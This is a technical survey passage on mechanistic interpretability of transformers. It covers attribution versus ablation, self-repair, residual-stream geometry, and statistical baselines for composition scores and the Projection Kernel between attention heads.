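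*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of removing a component. The direct effect is the change in a logit when everything else is held fixed, and the total effect is the change when the whole model is rerun without the component. Attribution measures the direct effect, provided the divisor is also frozen. In the rerun without A, B wrote nothing and the stream ended as (1, 0, 2, 0). The logit fell by only 0.30, to 2.68, although A's attribution was 1.79. So attribution is exact for one forward pass, but we can't use it to determine what the model would have done without A.

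### Streams that grow with depth

In 2023, researchers ran dozens of prompts through the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL and measured the length of the stream vector after each layer. It grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times as long. So if layer 5 writes a vector and no later component changes it, layer 41 reads it at about a fifth of its original strength. The first token of the input doesn't follow this pattern, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the stream gets shorter over part of the network.

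Adding random vectors would lengthen the stream somewhat, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and adding a perpendicular vector always increases length. But a perpendicular write would have to be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.045$. The writes in GPT-2 XL are shorter than that, so they must point partly in the stream's existing direction.

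Much of the growth seems to be built into the weights. The Frobenius norms of the OV matrices increase with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and some later MLP layers produce growing outputs even when they receive random vectors of a fixed length. One proposed reason is that components receive only the normalised stream. Cancelling an old vector exactly would require its unnormalised length, but a component can make the vector less important just by writing something larger.

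*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports that individual coordinates of the stream are strongly continuous from layer to layer. The additive design would produce much of this continuity even if the layers wrote random vectors. If each layer added a perpendicular vector 30% as long as the stream, successive states would still have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

### Components that erase earlier writes

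Despite the difficulty of exact cancellation, some components do remove what others wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied this in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. They measure how much of a write $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

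In our example, the ratio of the final stream to the embedding is 4/5, because B has removed a fifth of the embedding.

On 300 samples of training text, the output of one first-layer head stayed almost fully present through the second layer. After the third layer's attention heads had written, the median share still present was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output. To test whether this erasure depended on reading that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from what the six heads read when computing their values. The share still present after the third layer's attention then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure did depend on it.

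This erasure makes attribution misleading, because the first head and the heads that erase it receive large attributions of opposite sign, which mostly cancel. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L correctly prefers "bottom" to "top", and attribution assigns part of that preference to the first head. Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text from 300 other samples. Its attribution hardly changed, so the head can't have been using the prompt to choose between the words. The same substitution strongly affected four other heads with high attributions. It works as a shuffled baseline because it keeps the head's weights and the compared tokens the same but breaks the link between the head's input and the correct answer.

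This result came from a single head in GELU-4L, a tiny model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in much larger models. They recorded each layer's total contribution on about 100,000 tokens and calculated the cosine between the contributions of each pair of layers. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect, so GPT-2, the most studied model in the field, may be a poor guide to how adjacent layers interact in other models.

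Patrawala and colleagues compared these cosines with two null distributions. The first treats both contributions as random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine would then have a standard deviation of 1/64, so −0.2 would be almost 13 standard deviations from zero. But each layer's outputs may cluster around certain directions, which would make large cosines more common. The second null distribution draws both contributions independently from the layers' real outputs, which preserves this clustering and removes only the dependence between the layers. Under this null, a typical reversal is about three standard deviations from the mean, which is still unusual.

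Neither comparison shows that one layer responds to the other, because both layers could be responding to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues therefore scaled a layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it, and the opposition changed almost in proportion. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, the opposition was absent early in training and appeared about a fifth of the way through. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce it.

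The later layer reverses only some of the earlier layer's contribution. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the later layer by a linear map and looked at the 50 directions in which the earlier layer's contribution was strongest. In each direction, the later layer tended either to cancel the contribution almost completely or to strengthen it by about half. These directions held only a little over 15% of the contribution's squared length. They suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this directly.

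### Later components that compensate

When A was deleted from the toy model, the logit fell by much less than A's attribution. Researchers call the gap self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Here it is −0.30 − (−1.79), or 1.49. Nothing in this model evolved to repair anything, although the name suggests a purpose. Deleting A reduced the divisor from 3.35 to 1.12, which alone added 1.79 to the logit, while the loss of B's contribution subtracted 0.30.

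McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation). For most prompts and layers, this did less damage than removing the layer's direct effect alone would do, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one case, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can't be the general explanation for backup behaviour, because DeepMind trained this model without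 it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

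Rushing and Nanda attribute part of this to normalisation. A head with a large direct effect usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the final stream. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. They tested this for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they used resample ablation, and on all of them when they replaced the head's output with zeros. Across many layers, the smaller divisor made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

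Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, deleting the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, at least, the neurons involved differ between prompts, and no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

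Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. Deleting a component gives only one measurement, which can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that was pushing back all along. They therefore varied a signal gradually. In four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters, one or two neurons carried just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They set these neurons to values between their normal one, $\lambda = 1$, and the one they take for the opposite statement, $\lambda = -1$, and measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions to the judgement. It followed a straight line:

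$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the later direction opposes the original signal even in the undisturbed model. Of 81 directions, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had reliably positive ones. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the measurements in between fairly well, which is evidence against a sudden switch. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

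They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This need not contradict the earlier figure of 30%, because the two percentages have different denominators, and changing one or two neurons presumably alters the length of the stream much less than replacing a whole head does.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copying stopped doing so almost completely, as one would expect if they had been in standing opposition to the retrieval heads. Other heads increased their contribution, but not when the experiment cut only the direct connections into them, so their response must depend on more than losing that direct input.

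Any large enough disturbance might also trigger compensation, regardless of what it removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in a vision model that combines attention with another type of layer. The paper compares removing a block with applying disturbances of the same size at the same position that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

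### Coordinates that stand out

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is surprising because the architecture favours no particular coordinates, so we would expect a large feature to be spread over many of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in the test data.

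To avoid using a threshold, they measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the coordinates of a vector built from features in random directions should too. Outliers increase it sharply. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

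The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah applied a random rotation to them. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, and randomises only how they line up with the coordinates, so the excess kurtosis must come from that alignment.

Layer normalisation treats coordinates separately, but it probably doesn't cause the outliers, since a model with a version of normalisation that ignores the choice of coordinates had outliers at least as strong. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic also seem an unlikely cause. Rotating a trained model's weights barely affected its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well as ordinary ones.

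When every layer in those models used the same rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers did their calculations. The outliers almost vanished when each layer used a different rotation, so the layers apparently have to share a set of coordinates for strong outliers to develop.

This left the Adam optimiser as the main candidate explanation. Adam adjusts the weights during training and scales each weight's update separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. The experiments rule out other causes but don't test Adam directly, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah present it as a provisional explanation.

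### Activations that favour some directions

A trained stream can also be uneven in ways unrelated to individual coordinates. In a 2026 post about the preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda studies how activations vary around the unembedding direction of the token that the model predicts. That direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes along which activations vary between prompts. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within about one degree of perpendicular, so the near-perpendicularity that Guda finds striking is what chance would give. If anything, the measured angles are slightly smaller than those between random directions.

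The amount of variation along different axes is more informative. One can summarise it with the participation ratio

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_m \lambda_m\right)^2}{\sum_m \lambda_m^2}$$

where $\lambda_m$ is now the variance along the $m$-th axis. If $d$ axes have equal variance, $k$ equals $d$, and if one axis has all of it, $k$ is 1. After removing the prediction direction, Guda found an effective dimension of about 4 in ten instruction-tuned models on a set of short questions, and about 14 on more varied story openings. The models' streams have between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions. The low numbers partly reflect the prompts, since the 224 questions were variants of 14 items, and adding more distinct items increased the dimension. They don't mean that a model uses only a handful of directions over all text.

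Throughout text generation, Guda also rotated activations within the subspace where they vary most. The output changed after about one token on average, compared with 23 tokens when the rotation was in a random 12-dimensional subspace. But a random subspace of that size contains only about 0.3% of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional stream, so the random intervention was also much weaker. Guda acknowledges that the random subspace isn't a clean control.

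When activations are spread unevenly across directions, larger overlaps occur by chance. For independent vectors centred on zero, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the effective dimension, rather than $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the full dimension of the stream. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions but an effective dimension of 14, the standard deviation would be 0.27, so a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable. The effect was smaller in Patrawala and colleagues' comparison of adjacent layers. If their null based on real outputs was centred near zero, its standard deviation was about 0.07, which corresponds to roughly 200 effective dimensions. A baseline of random directions would have made the same overlap look about four times as far from chance.

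## Comparing the weights of two heads with random matrices and random subspaces

A model's activations depend on the text it processes, so measuring them can miss connections that the model doesn't use on the chosen texts. The weights are the same for every text, and researchers can calculate from them alone how well the directions in which one head writes match the directions that a later head reads. The standard measure of this match is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced and compared with random matrices.

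### The composition score

Let $W$ be the OV matrix of the head that writes, and $R$ the matrix through which the later head reads. The score is

$$C(R, W) = \frac{\lVert R W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

As before, $R$ is $W_{QK}^\top$ for Q-composition, $W_{QK}$ for K-composition and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. Q-composition uses the transpose because the query is to the left of $W_{QK}$ in the attention score.

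The score lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying all of a head's weights by a constant doesn't change it. Its numerator, the norm of the product of the two matrices, is the typical length of the output when random vectors with no preferred direction pass through both. Real stream vectors have preferred directions, which the score doesn't reflect.

In the four-coordinate example, A's OV matrix has norm 3 and B's has norm 1.73. Their product has norm 5.20, so the V-composition score from A to B is 5.20/(3 × 1.73) = 1. Both matrices have a single channel, and B reads exactly the direction in which A writes. If B came first, A would read only the first coordinate of what B writes, and the score would be 0.19. For two single-channel matrices, the score is the absolute cosine between the writer's output direction and the reader's input direction.

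Each head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 channels. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, write the squared score in terms of all of them:

$$C^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sum_{j=1}^{64} p_i \, q_j \cos^2 \theta_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the reader's $i$-th input direction and the writer's $j$-th output direction. The weight $p_i$ is the reader's $i$-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all its squared singular values, and $q_j$ is defined the same way for the writer. Each set of weights sums to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of 4,096 squared cosines.

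### What two random heads would score

The squared cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions is $1/d$ on average. A weighted average of such values also has an expected value of $1/d$, whatever the weights. If two matrices are randomly oriented relative to each other, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C^2\right] = \frac{1}{d}$$

For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, this gives a typical score of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016. A score of 0.03 is therefore slightly below chance in the first model and almost twice chance in the second.

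The singular values affect the score's spread around its average but not the average itself. If both heads distribute their strength evenly over 64 channels, the score averages thousands of cosines, and its standard deviation is about 0.0004. If a single channel dominates each head, the score is close to the absolute cosine of one random pair, which varies far more. A score of 0.05 would be about 38 standard deviations above the mean for the evenly spread heads, but single-channel heads would exceed it by chance about one time in six. Subtracting 0.036 from every score corrects for the chance level but doesn't show which of the remaining differences are surprising. That requires computing the null distribution for each pair of heads from their singular values.

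### The 2021 baseline and its error

Elhage and colleagues calculated the three composition scores for every pair of heads in a two-layer attention-only model. They subtracted the average they had measured for random matrices of the same shape from each score. Only K-composition scores were clearly above that average, and only for pairs that included one first-layer head, the previous-token head that feeds the induction heads. They reported that most pairs scored well below the random average.

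They concluded that most heads in the model don't compose substantially with other heads. These heads work alone, as in a one-layer model, and predict the next token from the current token and one earlier token. Random orientation alone would give a score of 0.036, so if most scores really were below that, it would suggest that training had steered heads away from each other's directions.

Chris Olah, one of the authors, later explained in a correction that the figure behind these claims was wrong. OV and QK matrices are large but have few channels, so the team had written a library that kept them as products of smaller matrices. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) or the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. The library also moved factors this way when it calculated the norm. For the toy heads,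 the product of B's matrix and A's has trace −1 in either order, but its norm is 5.20 in one order and 1 in the other.

For K-composition, the team had meant to calculate the first of these norms, but the library calculated the second or a similar rearrangement:

$$\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \, W_O W_V \rVert_F \qquad\qquad \lVert W_K \, W_O W_V \, W_Q^\top \rVert_F$$

In both, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the earlier one. The first norm is large if the earlier head writes to the directions that the later head's keys read from. The second is large only if the earlier head also moves information from the directions that the later head's query uses. An induction head needs this combination because it compares the current token with a token that the previous-token head has moved. The faulty calculation therefore gave large values for induction and small values for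 most other composition.

In the corrected figure, K-composition from the previous-token head is as important as before. But two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the claim that only one first-layer head matters is wrong. Olah wrote that the model had more composition than the original figure had indicated.

He did not revisit the claim that most pairs score below random matrices, though the faulty routine gives a reason to doubt it. For random factors with dimensions 768 and 64, the second norm is on average about 3.5 times smaller than the first. If the team calculated the random baseline correctly but used the faulty routine for the trained scores, that error alone would have put most pairs below the baseline. If they used the faulty routine for both, the comparison was fair but used a different quantity.

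The bug affected only that one figure. A separate experiment, which measured loss as paths grew longer, also supports the finding that V-composition contributes little in this model. But one author later acknowledged that the team had misunderstood the model's induction heads. They had chosen the model as the simplest example of composition they could find, not as a typical one.

### Testing whether a head copies

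Reversing the sign of every weight in a head's output matrix would turn a head that promotes the tokens it attends to into one that suppresses them, but it wouldn't change any composition score, because the scores are computed from norms. Elhage and colleagues therefore used eigenvalues to look for copying.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A head's matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ maps an attended token to changes in the logits. If this matrix has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The combination might be broad, such as plural words, or narrow, such as different capitalisations of one word.

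A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, along with many complex ones. The positive and negative eigenvalues balance because negating a random matrix gives an equally likely matrix with every eigenvalue negated. Mathematicians have worked out the full distribution for Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The copying matrix is a product of several matrices, so that result doesn't strictly apply to it. Elhage and colleagues therefore also checked randomly initialised weights, whose eigenvalues seemed to follow the same pattern.

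In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough for the heads to count as significantly copying, which matched their direct inspection of the weights. They compared the trained and random patterns by eye and gave no z-score, but a strong bias towards positive values is unlikely in a random matrix.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token promotes itself. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

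$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

The example matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues only show that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal itself and suggested counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. The measures gave similar results, but the researchers considered none of them fully reliable. In slightly larger models, they also found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense, a looser kind of copying.

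They also applied the test to the two-layer model. An induction head should have positive eigenvalues in both the matrix that matches the current token with an earlier one and the matrix that copies. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both. A large norm doesn't make eigenvalues positive, so the result isn't circular, even though the team had selected these heads for their strong K-composition and the matching matrix contains the K-composition term. The bug doesn't affect this argument, because the faulty norm also ignored sign, and cyclically reordering factors is valid for eigenvalues.

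### Why the score is noisy in larger models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried the score on GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuit has known connections between heads. For example, the duplicate-token head 3.0 (head 0 of layer 3, both counted from zero) sends information to the S-inhibition head 7.9, which influences the queries of the name mover 9.9. But pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than other pairs. Merullo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of induction heads by Singh and colleagues as having had the same problem outside toy models.

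One cause is that the other channels dilute a single strong connection. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong channels, and one of the writer's output directions exactly matches one of the reader's input directions. If the other directions are random, this match raises the score only from 0.036 to 0.039. The increase would be easy to detect among random heads, but trained heads differ from one another for many other reasons.

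Conversely, a few strong channels can determine the result. Yamagiwa and colleagues examined the five highest-scoring pairs of heads for each kind of composition in GPT-2 small. For many of these pairs, between ten and a hundred of the 4,096 terms accounted for most of the squared score. A high score may therefore reflect the alignment of a few strong directions even when the two subspaces otherwise hardly overlap.

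The order of the singular values also affects the score. Suppose two heads use the same two directions, and the writer's singular values are 10 and 1. If the reader's are also 10 and 1, the score is 0.99. If they are 1 and 10, it falls to 0.14, although the shared subspace is the same. Heads with evenly spread singular values also can't reach a score of 1. Two heads with 64 equal singular values and identical subspaces score only 0.125. One proposed remedy is to divide instead by the largest norm the product could have, given both sets of singular values. Two heads with the same directions in the same order of strength would then always score 1.

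In GPT-2 small, the norms of QK matrices are largest in the first layer and fall with depth, while those of OV matrices rise. V-composition scores tend to be lower where the norms are large, with a rank correlation of −0.39, even though dividing by the norms is meant to remove such differences. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that standard preprocessing, which simplifies the weights without changing the model's output, alters the scores substantially, so two researchers could get different scores for functionally the same model.

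### Splitting a head into single channels

To reduce the dilution, Merullo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to write each OV matrix as a sum of parts with one channel each:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{j=0}^{63} s_j\, u_j v_j^\top$$

Part $j$ reads along $v_j$, multiplies by the singular value $s_j$ and writes along $u_j$. Its composition score with a reader is

$$C(R,\, s_j u_j v_j^\top) = \frac{\lVert R\, u_j \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert_F}$$

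The singular value cancels, so a weak part can score as high as a strong one. A randomly oriented part still has an expected squared score of $1/d$. But in the example with one perfectly matching direction, the matching part scores 0.125, compared with 0.039 for the whole head.

The results for the S-inhibition heads were much clearer than before. When paired with the queries of name mover 9.9, part 8.6.2, the third of the 64 parts of head 8.6, scored 5 standard deviations above that head's average part and far above the whole head. The other S-inhibition heads had similar dominant parts, and removing the top part from a head usually weakened the head's influence on the name mover. The duplicate-token head 3.0 fed the values of the S-inhibition heads mainly through two of its parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2.

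The baseline here is a head's other parts. This keeps the layer, the writing head and the reader fixed, so differences in norm between layers can't explain the result. But those parts are trained channels too, and picking the highest of 64 makes a large value more likely. We can use random directions to estimate how much this selection matters. In the least favourable case, a single channel dominates the reader, and the scores follow the long-tailed distribution of absolute cosines. At least one of 64 random parts would then score 5 or more standard deviations above the mean about 1% of the time. The probability is much smaller if the reader's channels are more even, so chance is unlikely to explain the high score of 8.6.2.

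For K-composition, Merullo and colleagues tested the previous-token head 4.11 with the induction head 5.5, and no part stood out. The two heads may still be connected. An S-inhibition head can work by conveying something as simple as whether to avoid the first or the second name, which fits in one dimension. A previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and that probably takes many directions. The method may therefore work only for connections that use few dimensions.

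Merullo and colleagues also used the score to search for unknown connections. Starting from part 7.9.6, they could pick out many heads of the IOI circuit by eye from the weights alone. They then scored every part of the heads before layer 9 against the queries of name mover 9.9. Four heads outside the known circuit stood out, and part 8.3.0 had the highest score.

This search covered 6,912 parts, so some high scores would occur by chance. Among that many random directions, the highest score would typically be about 0.05 if the reader's channels were equally strong and 0.14 if one channel dominated. A separate test suggests that head 8.3 has a recognisable function. After a sentence mentioning a noun such as "pork", the head attended to the noun about 35% of the time when the next verb suited it ("eating") and 5% when it didn't ("drinking"). Merullo and colleagues used 84 pairs of this kind.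 The test did not examine the link to the name mover, however, and steering along that link gave inconsistent results.

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. Heads in these models therefore have no single QK matrix, so the Q- and K-composition scores can't be calculated in the usual way, but V-composition isn't affected. In Pythia-160M, which uses rotary embeddings, Merullo and colleagues found an induction head with a strong V-connection to one part of an S-inhibition head.

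### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues used a measure that ignores the singular values and depends only on the subspace one head writes to and the subspace another reads from. For Q-composition, these are the spaces spanned by the columns of the writer's $W_O$ and the rows of the reader's $W_Q$.

The comparison uses principal angles. Take one vector of length 1 from each subspace and choose the pair with the smallest angle between them. This is the first principal angle, $\theta_1$. Then repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are no directions left. For two $m$-dimensional subspaces, this gives $m$ angles. The Projection Kernel adds up their squared cosines:

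$$\mathrm{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

For example, the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so the first angle is 0. The second is 90 degrees, and the Projection Kernel is 1. If the wall leans until it is at 60 degrees to the floor, the kernel rises to 1.25. The kernel is 0 when every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and $m$ when the subspaces are identical. If two subspaces are spanned by directions from the same set of mutually perpendicular directions, the kernel equals the number of those directions they share.

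In practice there is no need to search for the angles. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two subspaces, then

$$\mathrm{PK}(S, S') = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

The Projection Kernel is the sum of $m^2$ squared dot products. For random subspaces, each is $1/d$ on average, so the expected value is $m^2/d$. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, this is 64²/768, or about 5.3 out of a possible 64. When all the nonzero singular values of both heads are 1, the composition score equals $\sqrt{\mathrm{PK}}/m$, which for random subspaces is again 0.036.

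Yamagiwa and colleagues approximate the full distribution for random subspaces by a normal distribution with variance

$$\frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)}$$

For GPT-2 small this gives a standard deviation of about 0.11, so even a value of 6 would be six standard deviations above chance.

They don't recommend using the distribution as a significance test, and their results show why. They compared every type of weight matrix in one head with every type in another, 16 combinations in all, and measured how far the observed values for each combination departed from the random distribution. Output matrices paired with the queries, keys or values of later heads departed strongly, as one would expect if heads communicate. But the largest departure was between the query matrices of different heads. Two heads can't send information to each other through their queries, so this overlap must mean they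 read from similar directions.

The overlap between the values of earlier heads and the outputs of later ones departed least from that of random subspaces, but its spread still differed noticeably. Information can't flow from a later layer to an earlier one, so this overlap doesn't describe a direct connection and can serve as a control. Trained subspaces evidently share some structure even when no information can pass between them. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore suggest building a baseline from the observed weights.

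### Testing the measures on the IOI circuit

In a two-layer attention-only model, the Projection Kernel for K-composition was large for only two pairs of heads, which connected the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and gave relatively higher values to many others.

Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled heads in GPT-2 small with the head classes of the IOI circuit, but recalculated which heads attend to the previous token or perform induction. This gave 36 labelled heads out of 144. They then ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by each measure and checked whether labelled heads appeared near the top. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25, the proportion of labelled heads, for a random one.

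| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The composition score does little better than chance overall, and only its K form is clearly above chance. The Projection Kernel does best for queries and keys, but for values it does worse than linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general measures of how similar two matrices are. The Projection Kernel also had the highest mean in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two models with different architectures.

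A measure scores well on this test by finding labelled heads, even if the two heads in a pair aren't known to communicate. Most name movers and related heads are in late layers, while the composition score picks out many unlabelled heads in early ones. A measure that simply favoured late layers might therefore do fairly well. Shuffling the labels among heads of the same layer would show how much of the difference comes from depth. Heads outside the IOI circuit may have strong connections that serve other tasks, and this test counts those connections as errors.

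Individual connections provide more direct evidence. The Projection Kernel was high from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6 and of two backup name movers, as expected from the circuit. It was also high from previous-token heads, including 4.11, to the keys of induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant part in this last kind of connection, and the two results are compatible if the heads pass information through many directions at once.

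The Projection Kernel has the opposite weakness. It can easily miss a narrow connection, because one perfectly shared direction between otherwise random subspaces raises it only from 5.3 to about 6.2. For instance, its values were small between the outputs of duplicate-token or induction heads and the keys of the S-inhibition heads, although Wang and colleagues had reported connections between them.

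Over all pairs, the two measures agree well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop is a selection effect, because pairs chosen for being high on at least one measure include many that are high on only one. But a list of the strongest connections will still depend heavily on the measure used.

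Using the Projection Kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues also noticed a head with no role in the original account of the circuit. Head 4.7 (L4H7 in their notation) reads its values from directions that many earlier heads write to, and it writes to directions that many later heads read, especially for their keys. They suspected that it was an identity head, one in which each token attends mainly to itself, and its attention patterns confirmed this. Such a head could collect what earlier heads have written at a position and pass it on to later ones. But anything written to the stream stays there for later heads to read, so the weights alone can't show what the model gains from this head.

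## Testing every connection in a model against chance

Ranking head pairs by the composition score or the Projection Kernel doesn't show how far down the list the real connections go. Wang treats this as a statistical testing problem. The communication map scores every pair of components in which one writes to the stream before the other reads it, and gives most scores their own null distributions. It covers seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, Pythia-160M, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B.

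### Scoring every pair

The test uses the composition score, extended to readers and writers of any shape. A neuron's read vector is a matrix with one row and its write vector is a matrix with one column, so the same formula applies. For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine between the first neuron's write vector and the second's read vector.

Connections fall into 18 classes. A head can read through its queries, keys or values, and the writer can be another head, a neuron, the embedding matrix or the position matrix, which makes 12 classes. Neurons read from the same four kinds of writer, and the unembedding matrix reads from heads and neurons, which adds 6. The Pythia models have no position matrix, so they have only 14 classes.

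GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later attention head. Each pair can connect in three ways, which makes 28,512 possible head-to-head connections. The model has 633 million possible connections in total, and 98% of them are between pairs of neurons. Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion possible connections.

Multiplying the full matrices for every pair of heads in Pythia-6.9B would take about $10^{17}$ operations. Wang avoids this by writing the squared norm as a trace and reordering its factors. For K-composition,

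$$\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O W_V \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(X^\top g_Q\, X\, g_V\right), \qquad X = W_K W_O,\quad g_Q = W_Q W_Q^\top,\quad g_V = W_V W_V^\top$$

Every matrix on the right-hand side is only as wide as one head. The reordering is valid here because it happens inside a trace, though the same kind of reordering caused the error in the 2021 composition figure. Mapping GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and mapping Pythia-6.9B takes 11 minutes.

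Before scoring, Wang folds the fixed part of layer normalisation into the weights. The formula leaves out rotary rotation, so in the Pythia models the Q- and K-composition scores strictly describe only a token attending to itself. The error may be small because Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's query and key coordinates, but its size is unknown.

### The rotation null distribution

To see what chance would produce, it helps to derive the weighted average of squared cosines from the previous section. Write the reader and the writer as sums of channels:

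$$R = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top, \qquad W = \sum_\ell s_\ell\, u_\ell v_\ell^\top$$

The reader takes its input along the directions $b_k$, and the writer puts its output along the directions $u_\ell$. Their product is

$$RW = \sum_{k,\ell} \sigma_k s_\ell\, (b_k \cdot u_\ell)\; a_k v_\ell^\top$$

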